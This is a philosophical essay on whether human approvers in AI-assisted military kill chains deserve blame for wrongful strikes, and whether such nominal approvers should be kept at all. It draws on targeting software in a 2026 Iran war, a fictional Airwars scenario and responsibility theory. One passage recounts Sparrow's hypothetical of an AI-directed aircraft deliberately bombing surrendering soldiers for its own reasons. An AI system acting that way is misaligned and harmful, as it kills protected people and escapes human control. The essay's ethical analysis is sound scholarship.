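# Moral Responsibility in Automated Kill Chains, and Whether to Remove the Human Who Only Nominally Decides

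## The kill chain, the person who approves, and what responsibility requires

A kill chain is the sequence of steps by which a military finds a target, strikes it and assesses the result. In an automated kill chain, software does much of the finding and recommends what to strike, but often a person must still approve each strike. That person may have only minutes to decide and may see little beyond what the software shows. This raises the questions of whether it is fair to hold the approver partly responsible for a strike they could barely judge, and whether a military should keep an approver in that position at all.

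The war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026 made both questions pressing. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) that American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days. Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform that merges intelligence from many sources to identify and rank targets, was central to the effort. It supported almost all of the American strikes, according to Hudson (2026) in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over targeting decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

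### From finding a target to striking it

American doctrine divides the kill chain into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Sandboxx's *What is a kill chain and why it matters for modern militaries* explains that a force uses intelligence to identify what it wants to hit, establishes the coordinates, follows any movement, chooses a weapon and something to launch it from, carries out the strike, and then finds out what the strike did. Approval is not a separate step in this list, but falls somewhere between choosing the weapon and firing it.

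People could run this chain quickly before modern AI. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes one case from the invasion of Iraq. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber changed course to strike, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater. Hussein survived, and American troops captured him that December, so hurried strikes on doubtful intelligence predate this software. The biggest change software has made is to the volume of decisions. According to a 2024 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, soldiers without Maven did everything by hand, from collecting the data to seeking and granting permission, with plenty of room for error. The ultimate goal with Maven was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical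 decisions an hour, which would leave 3.6 seconds for each if one person took them in turn.

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* follows one fictional target to show where software is used. Two neighbouring countries are at war. Algorithms scan satellite images of a town for changes, and over a month they flag twelve sites, among them a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The military starts tracking the phone of anyone who enters. Software intercepts and translates a text message from one of the phones, and the words "launching soon" trigger an emergency protocol. The analyst on shift does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable.

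In the next step, identification, telecoms records match the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo. A scoring system uses residents' posts, contacts, calls and movements to rate from 1 to 10 how likely they are to belong to the enemy army. Christo gets a 7, the threshold for classifying someone as a member. The analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject the rating. They scroll through machine-translated posts, skip some of the remaining evidence and confirm it. Command quickly signs off and sends a drone. Its vision software labels four people loading trucks as military-aged males, based on their size and gait. The analyst recommends a strike before the convoy can leave. The strike and the assessment of its effects complete the chain.

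Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, wrote the story as a warning, and all the bad luck in it pushes toward the same outcome, so it isn't evidence of how often such things happen. But it does show how much happens before a human decides anything about Christo. Software has chosen where to look, translated the message and produced the score, and someone else had earlier set the threshold at seven. Real targeting can have a similar general structure. The Kentucky National Guard reports that in one American artillery brigade, AI filters the data by parameters that users set, people validate the target against the commander's objective, and the confirmed target can then pass into the system that generates fire missions.

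The final step, assessment, matters to the approver too. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, says the biggest risk lies more in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards than in whether a human or a machine makes the decision. An analyst who never learns who the scored people turned out to be cannot know how far to trust the next scores.

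### Which loop?

The system that scored Christo is a decision-support system, which is software that recommends targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the V2U, a Russian drone that can reportedly find, choose and attack a target with no operator involved. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has picked.

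Much of the debate uses a different vocabulary. With a human in the loop, someone must approve each strike. With a human on the loop, the system can proceed by itself while someone supervises and can stop it. With humans out of the loop, nobody acts after activation. These terms do not correspond neatly to the Pentagon's. Just Security matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons, whereas the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) uses "semi-autonomous" for systems with a human on the loop. The Pentagon's category of autonomous weapons includes those that an operator supervises and can override, as Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* records.

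The categories are also hard to separate in practice. *Warfare* classes a sentry gun that fires on anything moving within an area as out of the loop, even though a commander can switch it off. The gun selects and attacks targets by itself, and no person can monitor and react at its speed. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can carry out a whole mission alone. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each target, Just Security reports. The same drone can therefore have an operator on the loop or in it, depending on what its users allow it to do.

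A more basic problem is that the labels are ambiguous until one says which loop is meant. An essay in the magazine Providence shows this with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot picks up an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, turns on its own radar, finds the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. The human is outside the loop if it covers only the interception, but inside it if it covers the decision to fire. In Christo's case, the analyst is inside the loop that ends in a strike and outside the ones that flagged the building, translated the text and calculated the score. Definitions that focus on the weapon miss these distinctions. In the Iran war, as Just Security points out, AI was already automating or advising on parts of the chain that come before and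 after aiming and firing.

Task & Purpose reports that American military leaders have repeatedly given assurances that humans will remain the final decision-makers on strikes, but official policy commits the United States to less. According to Providence, the only American commitment to keeping a human in the loop is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and covers nuclear weapons. For other weapons, Directive 3000.09 calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The United States has deliberately left that phrase vague, arguing that the right level varies with the circumstances. By July 2026 the White House had ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

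### What it takes to be responsible

Calling someone responsible for a death can mean that they helped cause it, that they deserve blame for it, or that they are legally liable for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they deserve blame for it. Blame is a response to someone who is morally responsible for doing wrong. Legal liability depends on what the law in force makes punishable or subject to compensation, and criminal law generally requires a guilty state of mind.

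A person or an institution can also have a duty to answer for an outcome, whether or not any individual is at fault. This means explaining what happened, investigating it and making amends. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. American officials have confirmed US involvement to several news outlets, but as of late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its internal investigation, according to O'Connor. The United States owes an account of that strike even if nobody who approved it deserves blame.

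Philosophers usually set two conditions on blame. The control condition is that people are morally responsible only for what is suitably under their control. The knowledge condition is that they must know what they are doing, or be at fault for not knowing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with John, who presses a button. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, it seems wrong to blame him. To be blameworthy, he would plausibly have to be aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong, what might result and, some philosophers add, that he had an alternative.

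Philosophers disagree about how much the approver must foresee to be responsible. Michael Zimmerman thinks that a person must believe his act could lead to the specific kind of event that occurred. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini accept a more general belief, such as that somebody might get hurt. The difference matters a great deal for an approver who has no particular reason to doubt the strike on the screen but knows that, over hundreds of approvals, some will kill the wrong people.

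On most views, ignorance also fails as an excuse when it is the person's own fault. If John threw away the instruction booklet unread, he may be to blame for Mary's arm because of that earlier failure. An approver who ignored the training on what a score of seven means may be to blame in the same way. It is much less clear whether an approver is to blame if their superiors gave them three minutes and no translator.

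Control is harder to define. On one natural view, it requires the power to change the outcome, which an approver lacks if refusing would only have sent the file to a more willing colleague. But many philosophers, following Harry Frankfurt, deny that responsibility requires alternatives. In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Mark Ravizza instead require "guidance control", which a person has when they act from their own process of deciding and that process is responsive to reasons.

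The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its discussion of compatibilism, illustrates guidance control with an example. Frank Zappa is playing the banjo because he wants to. Unknown to him, a demon named Jerry Garcia will make him play if he shows any sign of stopping. Garcia never has to step in. Zappa could not have done otherwise, but he still plays of his own free will because his own reasoning led him to play. That reasoning was also responsive to reasons. If Jimi Hendrix had asked him to play guitar, and Garcia had not been there, he would have switched. Under hypnosis, he would have kept playing the banjo whatever reasons there were to stop, and he would have lacked guidance control. Fischer and Ravizza require the process to show an understandable pattern of recognising reasons, including moral ones, and at least some capacity to act on them, but it need not respond to every good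 reason.

An approver's responsibility depends on whether the process that led them to say yes would have led them to say no if there had been good reason to, even if the strike would have gone ahead anyway. The answer depends on how one describes the process. If it is the analyst's ordinary judgment, it is responsive, because an analyst who is shown a photograph of a classroom will refuse. If it is three minutes of confirming scores on a screen, it might produce a yes almost regardless of who the target is, because contrary evidence would rarely reach the analyst. Some critics already object that Fischer and Ravizza look at the powers of mechanisms when they should look at the powers of people. The same difficulty makes it tempting to treat knowledge as a component of control, as a minority of philosophers do according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic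 Condition for Moral Responsibility*.

### Two questions and three arrangements

Whether partial blame is fair to the approver depends on these conditions and on what "partial" means. It can mean that the approver deserves milder blame than someone with full control would, or that the approver is one of many people at fault, along with designers, commanders and officials. One can be true without the other, since a person may be fully to blame for a small contribution or only slightly to blame for a decisive one.

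Whether to remove the approver is a question of institutional design, which can't be settled by deciding whether they deserve blame. Even if approvers are blameless, removing them would lead to more deaths if they stop one bad strike in a hundred. And even if they deserve some blame, their presence could do harm overall if their signature encourages everyone else in the chain to take less care. Arguing that approvers should be removed because they are blameless requires further premises, such as that they do nothing except absorb the blame for a system they barely control (a "moral crumple zone", in Madeleine Elish's phrase) and that giving them real control is not an option. Those are claims about how particular militaries work, and they need evidence.

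Theories that justify blame by its effect on future behaviour bring the two questions closer together. Moritz Schlick and J. J. C. Smart held this view, on which it makes sense to blame approvers if that makes them more careful. The standard objection is that this reasoning could, in exceptional cases, support blaming people whom everyone knows to be innocent. Even on Schlick's terms, blame achieves little with an approver who has neither the time nor the information to do better.

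If the approver is removed, humans remain in the causal chain, because people still design the software, choose the threshold, order the operation and switch the system on. *Warfare* argues that, with present-day weapons, the operator who decided to use the system may be a better candidate for blame than the tool, though it grants that blaming that decision for a machine's unpredictable behaviour can seem unfair. Providence notes that, under Directive 3000.09, those who authorise or use an autonomous weapon remain responsible for complying with the law of war.

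How far that responsibility extends is uncertain. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, so it searches for them one by one. If the swarm then attacks something unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is liable. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when someone should answer for a wrongful harm but nobody can fairly be blamed.

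That leaves three arrangements, which can be compared using Christo's case. In Airwars's account, approval is nominal. The analyst's confirmation is formally necessary, but they have three minutes, a machine translation and no realistic way to check the translation. Under real control, which many advocates call meaningful human control, the analyst could wait for the translator, examine the basis for the score and refuse without penalty, and no strike would happen until they had finished checking. This would take longer, and sometimes the convoy would get away. With no approval of individual strikes, a commander would decide in advance on the area, the period and the score at which the system may attack, and would answer for those settings, but nobody would consider Christo in particular.

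This third arrangement can include a supervisor who can call off attacks. In a slow operation, that might be a substantial safeguard. But a supervisor who has to watch dozens of engagements at once, each over in seconds, can judge whether Christo is a soldier no better than the analyst who had three minutes.

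## The case that an approver without control bears no share of the blame

Suppose that Christo was a civilian and that the strike killed him. The analyst who confirmed his score had three minutes and a translation they could not check. On one view, the analyst deserves no blame for his death, not even a small part of it. The argument for this view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person deserves blame for a wrongful death only if they had suitable control over what led to it, and either knew what they were doing or were at fault for not knowing.
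2. A nominal approver, whose approval is formally necessary but who lacks the time, information or authority to judge the strike, has neither the control nor the knowledge, and is not at fault for lacking them.
3. Even a small share of blame needs some control to rest on.
4. So it is unreasonable to blame a nominal approver even in part.

The conclusion follows from the premises. It concerns only blame, so the analyst could still have a duty to explain what they saw and why they confirmed it. Most of the support for the premises comes from writers who were discussing other people, such as the operators of learning machines or the officers who send autonomous weapons into battle.

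### Why blame needs control

The way people already assign responsibility for machines supports the first premise. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, observes that a manufacturer specifies how a machine will behave, and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for what it does within that specification. The operating manual transfers control because it lets the operator predict what the machine will do. The manual can be implicit. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects candles to explode.

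Matthias then imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control. Radio signals take 20 minutes to travel from Earth, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. The technician's commands helped cause the loss, but we would not hold the technician responsible for it. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss as it does with other accidents.

In a second version, the vehicle learns by storing an image of each stretch of ground with an estimate of how hard that stretch was to cross, and it uses these records to choose its route. It falls into a hole again, but this time the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly written, and that the vehicle was acting on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias thinks that such cases, which he calls the responsibility gap, will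 become common because a machine that learns while in use has to make mistakes to improve.

These examples support the control condition, but they don't show how much control is enough. Matthias writes that an operator with reduced control bears "less or no responsibility", so an approver with a little control might still bear a little blame. He takes the idea of suitable control from Fischer and Ravizza but adds that the person must be able to choose among alternatives, which their account of guidance control does not require. An analyst whose refusal would only have sent the file to a more willing colleague may therefore have enough control for Fischer and Ravizza but not for Matthias.

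One can also find the approver's position unfair and still reject the premise. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, objects that autonomous weapons force people to take on the moral weight, the blame and if necessary the punishment for acts they can neither directly control nor reasonably expect to predict. Bellaby still holds the people behind the weapon responsible. However much the weapon has learned, he argues, it remains bound by its programming and serves its operator's will, so a person's distance from the act does not dilute their responsibility. Bellaby treats the unfairness as a reason not to use such weapons.

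If people could neither control nor predict what a weapon did, it is unclear why they deserve blame for it. If they do deserve blame, it is presumably for something they did control, such as the decision to build or use the weapon. A nominal approver usually made neither decision.

### Programmer, commander and machine

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known attempt to find someone to blame for a machine's decision. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagines an aircraft, directed by sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The machine has not malfunctioned or confused its orders. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that their deaths would frighten onlookers. A human who did this would be charged with a war crime.

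Sparrow first considers the programmers. They are to blame if they were negligent, but if they warned the military that the system could attack the wrong targets, whoever deploys it accepts that risk. The more autonomous the system is, the more it can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. At some point, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

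The commanding officer is the usual candidate for blame. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that some shells will miss, and answers for the people they kill. Sparrow agrees that this may be the right model for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But militaries value autonomous weapons because the weapons are supposed to choose targets well. If the machine really chooses, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it, and blaming the officer means blaming them for a decision they did not control.

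The last candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow assumes that punishment requires suffering of a kind that other people could take seriously. If we punished a machine and then learned that it was innocent, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it. A machine like that would be a moral person, and its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines to war.

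Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but understand too little to deserve punishment for what they do. He expects machines to remain like this for the foreseeable future. He also thinks that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, since the least we owe an enemy is that somebody answers for the decision to kill them. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill, for whose deaths nobody can answer, or to the officer who takes the blame.

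Sparrow grants that requiring a human to approve every use of lethal force would avoid this dilemma for a time, although he expects the speed of combat and the vulnerability of communication links to lead militaries to drop the requirement. But he also describes a fighter pilot whose AI system turns radar data into icons that mark each object as friend or foe and show how threatening it is. The pilot fires at an icon that turns out to be wrong. Sparrow leaves open whether we can still hold the pilot responsible. His reasoning about the officer suggests that we can't, at least if the pilot had no way to check the icon. If it is unfair to blame an officer for the choices of a machine the officer sent into battle, it seems at least as unfair to blame someone who did not decide to use the machine, gather its data or set its threshold.

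Sparrow's argument for ruling out the programmers and the officer is harder to apply to present-day targeting software, because it depends on a machine that acts on something like its own desires, beliefs and values. The software that gave Christo a 7 does not. The people who built it, or who decided that a 7 was enough, may be at fault in ordinary ways. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich goes further and denies that commanders lack control even over autonomous weapons. But the approver's defence does not depend on a responsibility gap, because the analyst can be blameless while someone else in the chain is to blame.

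Sparrow's more recent comments help show how little a nominal approver decides. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he discusses a Russian drone that reportedly killed three Ukrainian civilians that summer. He doubted press descriptions of the drone as fully autonomous, because a person had chosen gas tanks as the kind of target, picked the service station and fired the drone towards it. By that measure, this person decided more about the drone's target than the analyst decided about Christo, even though only the analyst would count as a human in the loop.

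### What the approver cannot find out

The second premise is partly a factual claim, and its truth depends on the system and the unit. An approver is there to check the machine and would have both knowledge and control if they could do so properly, but Matthias gives two reasons why they may be unable to. The machine may have information the approver lacks, or it may handle too many variables too quickly for a person to follow, as the controller of 16 lifts in a 90-storey building does. Christo's analyst faced both problems, since the score rested on more evidence than they had time to read.

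Matthias also argues that demanding an expert check in every case makes no sense. One of his examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas where no senior pathologist is available. If every machine could have an expert beside it, he writes, nobody would need the machine. This argument does not fit targeting very well, because militaries do have analysts and translators, and they use software partly to get through more targets than those people could handle alone. The approver therefore has three minutes because someone chose that pace. Although this weakens the claim that nobody could have checked, it gives more reason to think the approver is not at fault for failing to.

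Time pressure and a machine's warning do not always remove control. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly believed that a computerised warning of an American missile launch was false and chose not to alert his superiors. Keating suggests that people have someone like Petrov in mind when they ask for a human in the loop. An approver who can doubt the machine and act on that doubt, as Petrov did, has at least some control, so the second premise is false of them.

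More time would also help only if the approver could find the relevant facts. An essay in MIT Technology Review from April 2026 describes an approver who cannot see that the plan they are approving relies on damage to a hospital. Such a person could check that the coordinates are right and the target is lawful, and still be mistaken about what they are authorising, whether they had three minutes or an hour with the same screen. They resemble John, who pressed a treadmill's button believing it was a light switch.

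Whether that ignorance excuses the approver depends on what they could have found out. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) describes a doctor who treats a patient with a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor did not know about the danger, but the medical literature documents it, and a simple test would have revealed the patient's condition. A lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known. The approver in the hospital case has no such literature or test. If the system had a button that listed everything the strike was likely to damage, and the approver never pressed it, they would be much more like the doctor.

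### Why people blame the approver anyway

If nominal approvers are blameless, we need to explain why so many people feel that whoever pressed the button must be at least partly at fault. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) offers an explanation. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but a moral crumple zone protects the system by shifting the blame to the human operator closest to the failure.

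One of her cases is the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to fix a clogged pipe accidentally stopped part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure but then jammed open, and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes could not replace the water because someone had left a valve closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that it was closed.

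The operators also had no direct reading of the cooling water level. They had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full throughout, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident primarily to human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but also claimed that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish points out that this leaves out a lot. The pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and the managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it. Workers had been following instructions to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. Someone had also designed a control room that misled the people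 inside it.

Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed to the accident and made it worse, and she does not claim that they did nothing wrong. Her evidence is about how the public and officials assigned blame after a few well-known accidents. It gives us a reason to distrust the feeling that the last person to act must bear part of the blame, since people seem to have that feeling whether or not the person had much control. But even if people tend to blame operators too much, the operators may still deserve some blame.

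Those operators also differ from a nominal approver like the analyst in Christo's case, who went along with the system. They overrode the automatic system, and the plant would probably have been safer if they had left it alone. But both the operators and the analyst had bad information and risked blame whichever way they decided. If the analyst had rejected a correct score and Christo had gone on to launch a rocket, people might have blamed the analyst for that too.

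### What a share of blame could be

The third premise is meant to rule out even a little blame when the analyst has no control at all. Many people would still assign some, even if they accept that the analyst is not fully to blame. But when a driver's brakes fail without warning, her share of the blame depends on what she could still do. If she could have steered away from a pedestrian and did not, she may deserve some blame for that. If the steering had failed as well, it would be odd to assign her a tenth of the blame for not stopping.

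One objection is that the approver shares the blame because they contributed to the strike. To measure contributions, Chockler and Halpern start from the idea that a cause makes a difference to an outcome, either in the actual circumstances or after some of them change. A person's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person's act. If the act made no causal contribution, the degree is 0.

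Suppose that a strike needs three officers' signatures, and all three sign. Any one of them could have stopped it, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. Now suppose that all three sign but one signature would have been enough. One officer's signature would have been decisive only if the other two had refused, so k is 2 and each officer's degree is 1/3. Chockler and Halpern's own example is a vote of 11 to 0. If five voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6 to 5 and each of the remaining six votes would have been decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6.

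| Arrangement | Other changes needed (k) | Degree of responsibility for each person | Sum of the degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people sign, and all three signatures are necessary | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Three people sign, and any one signature is enough | 2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Eleven people vote in favour, and six votes are enough | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6 |

The sums differ because the formula does not divide up a fixed quantity. Blame for Christo's death can be partial in the same way, so that blaming the analyst does not leave less blame for the commander or the software company. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, adding a third mandatory signature does not reduce the responsibility of the first two signers. American tort law often works similarly, in that a defendant's responsibility does not shrink just because somebody else also caused the injury. We therefore can't argue that the analyst must deserve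 some blame because the other people's shares fall short of the whole.

The measure also gives a nominal approver a degree of responsibility of 1, the highest possible, if the strike cannot happen without their confirmation. An analyst who had three minutes to decide gets the same score as one who had three days. The calculation tests whether the strike would still have happened if the analyst had refused, but does not take into account whether the analyst was in a position to see any reason to refuse.

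The same formula works for objects. Chockler and Halpern use it to study which parts of a computer system matter most. A component whose failure alone would change the outcome also gets a 1, as would a fuse in the drone's launcher if the drone could not take off without it. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, and they deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, both of which they think are necessary for moral questions. By their measure, Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Deciding whether he acted wrongly would also require considering what else he could have done and what would have followed.

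Even as a measure of criticality, the number depends on how one describes the situation. Two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 or 1/2, depending on whether we may suppose that Billy, whose aim is perfect, might have missed. The analyst with a more willing colleague next door is in much the same position as Suzy. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, sees this dependence as an advantage because it focuses the debate on which model best describes the world. But the moral disagreement about the analyst is over how well the analyst was able to judge, which none of these models includes.

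### Approving strikes at a known error rate

Chockler and Halpern have a second measure, the degree of blame, that does take account of what a person believed. It is the degree of responsibility the person should have expected to have, given what they believed before acting. This is calculated as the average of their degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible, weighted by probability. In a firing squad of ten marksmen, one has live bullets, the others have blanks, and nobody knows who has which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

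Suppose an approver knows that the software picks the wrong person 10% of the time and has no other information about the target. The strike needs their approval and will kill whoever the software has picked. Approving has a 10% chance of making them fully responsible for a wrongful death and a 90% chance of no wrongful death, so their degree of blame is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. If any one of three approvers could have authorised the strike and all three did, each approver's degree of blame falls to about 0.03.

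This looks like the kind of small share that the third premise rules out. And it would be strange to call the approver ignorant of what they were doing. They knew they were taking a one-in-ten risk of killing the wrong person, even though they did not know that Christo was the wrong person. Over a hundred approvals, they should expect about ten such deaths.

However, the figure depends on which beliefs we use. An approver who wrongly thinks the software is infallible has a degree of blame of 0, which would reward gullibility. Chockler and Halpern note that one can instead use the beliefs that a person should have had. The gullible approver's degree of blame then returns to 0.1 if the unit publishes the error rate, and rises close to 1 if the approver could easily have called a translator and learned the truth about Christo. But before anyone can calculate the figure this way, they have to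 judge what the approver should have known, which depends on how much the approver could have found out in the time they had.

The measure also gives the wrong answer for people who know what will happen but cannot appreciate its moral significance. Suppose that one of Sparrow's child soldiers has been told, correctly, that pressing a button will kill the people in a house. The measure assigns the child a degree of blame of 1, the maximum, even though such a child is not fit to be punished. So the measure cannot show by itself that an approver deserves a tenth of the blame, or any blame.

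Matthias objects to relying on error rates for a different reason. Even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, he writes, errors can still happen, so the figure does not help settle who is responsible for one. This seems right about the individual strike, because a 10% error rate gives the analyst no more reason to reject Christo as a target than anyone else with the same score. To save him on that basis, the analyst would also have had to refuse the nine strikes in ten that had the right target.

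But the error rate gives the analyst a reason to consider whether to approve strikes on this basis at all. That decision is separate from confirming Christo's score, and the analyst may have had more control over it. Whether approving the strikes was wrong depends on the alternatives, including how often people make the same mistake without the software and what would happen if the strikes stopped. A conscript who faces prison for refusing has little choice. An officer who knew the error rate and could have asked for another post, but stayed to advance their career, had some knowledge and some control. The argument does not show that this officer is blameless, even if nobody in that position could have known that Christo was a civilian.

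## The case that people in the chain remain responsible

An officer who knows the software's error rate and could ask for another post, but stays to advance their career, seems to deserve some blame for what follows. Several philosophers think many people in an automated kill chain are in a similar position. They have mostly written about commanders who send autonomous weapons into battle, but some of their arguments apply to the approver too.

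### Grounds for blaming the approver

The simplest reason to hold the approver responsible is that they could have refused. Miller (2025) divides the work of a strike among an analyst who identifies the target, a commander who gives the order and an operator who fires. The operator acts under orders but still freely chooses to pull the trigger. Miller thinks they should not fire if, for instance, the strike would be unlawful or there is no time to consult the commander. Analysts are also responsible for their own judgments, and have to resist relying too heavily on the software's selections. Christo's analyst could not find out who Christo was, and knew this. On this view, having only three minutes gave the analyst a reason to refuse and does not excuse them for confirming.

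Nominal approvers may be to blame for giving their approval even if their ignorance is not their fault. Suppose an office worker certifies a document without reading it because their manager gave them no time. They may be at fault for signing it, even though they aren't at fault for missing an error in it. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) similarly compares trusting an algorithm without questioning it to ordering fire based on an unverified report.

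*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) describes a case that resembles the approver's. A soldier far from the battlefield gives a drone information about a terror suspect. The drone searches the area, and the soldier assesses the result and orders it to fire. Because of a manufacturing defect, the drone kills the wrong person. The chapter concludes that the soldier is less responsible than if they had used a pistol, but still responsible to some degree. This conclusion rests partly on what most people would feel, and Elish's work on human operators gives reason to distrust such feelings. The case also does not specify whether the soldier could have noticed that anything was wrong.

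If an approver can never verify anything, a duty to refuse unverified strikes amounts to a duty to refuse the job. This leads to a second ground for responsibility, which philosophers call tracing. It bases responsibility for a later outcome on an earlier choice the person controlled. The usual example is a drunk driver. By the time he hits someone he may be too drunk to brake, but we blame him because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. The same 2025 chapter uses a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car during the seizure but knew the risk when they got in.

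For an approver, the earlier choice would be accepting the post, or staying in it after learning what it involved. Someone who volunteers to confirm scores at three minutes each, knowing that there will often be no translator, has a weaker excuse when the lack of time and translation leads to a death. But the comparison with a drunk driver works only if accepting the post was wrong or reckless. Some officers might take it because they expect to catch more mistakes than their predecessor did. They are more like a doctor who agrees to work in an overcrowded hospital. If a patient dies because the doctor had three minutes to examine them, we don't usually blame the doctor for taking the job.

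A third ground is complicity. The philosopher Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, even if their contribution made no difference. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. Many crews dropped their bombs when the firestorm was already burning, so no single crew's bombs changed much, but each crew had knowingly joined in destroying the city.

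It is less clear what Christo's analyst joined. The crews over Dresden were trying to burn a city, whereas the analyst was part of an effort to kill enemy soldiers, and killing a civilian was a failure of that effort. For the analyst to be complicit in Christo's death, the shared plan would have to be wrong in a way the analyst knew about. It might be wrong if the unit had decided to treat everyone with a score of 7 as a soldier, accepting that many would not be.

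If the error rate is 10%, an analyst who approves 1,000 strikes should expect about 100 of them to be mistaken, though they can't tell which. If the errors are independent, there will very probably be between 80 and 120 mistaken strikes, and the chance of at least one passes 99% by the 44th approval. Under this aggregate argument, the analyst can be blameless for failing to identify Christo as a civilian and still be to blame for approving 1,000 strikes that they knew would kill about a hundred people like him.

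A thought experiment in Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) supports this. A killer has two victims at his mercy and a machine that will kill exactly one of them at random. He switches it on, and the first victim dies. He did not control which one died, but that obviously does not excuse him. Himmelreich uses the case to discuss commanders, but it also suggests that approvers are not excused just because they did not know which hundred people were the wrong ones.

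The killer, though, had no good reason to use the machine, while 900 of the analyst's strikes hit their intended targets. Whether those strikes could justify the other hundred depends on what they achieved and whether a more careful process could have achieved it too. Another problem is that the analyst saw the names one at a time, perhaps over months, and nobody asked them to decide on all thousand strikes together. Their only decision about the whole thousand was whether to keep doing the job, so the aggregate argument relies on the same choice as tracing does.

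### Coercion, ignorance and the replacement

Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018), in *Lethal Military Robots*, hold that people are responsible for a decision only insofar as they made it freely and knowingly. Many approvers lacked that freedom or knowledge. A conscript who never chose the post made no earlier choice that we could trace Christo's death to. They could still refuse, but it is hard to demand that of someone who would go to prison for it. Kutz's argument is also much weaker when applied to a conscript, because someone who takes part under threat has not really made the group's project their own.

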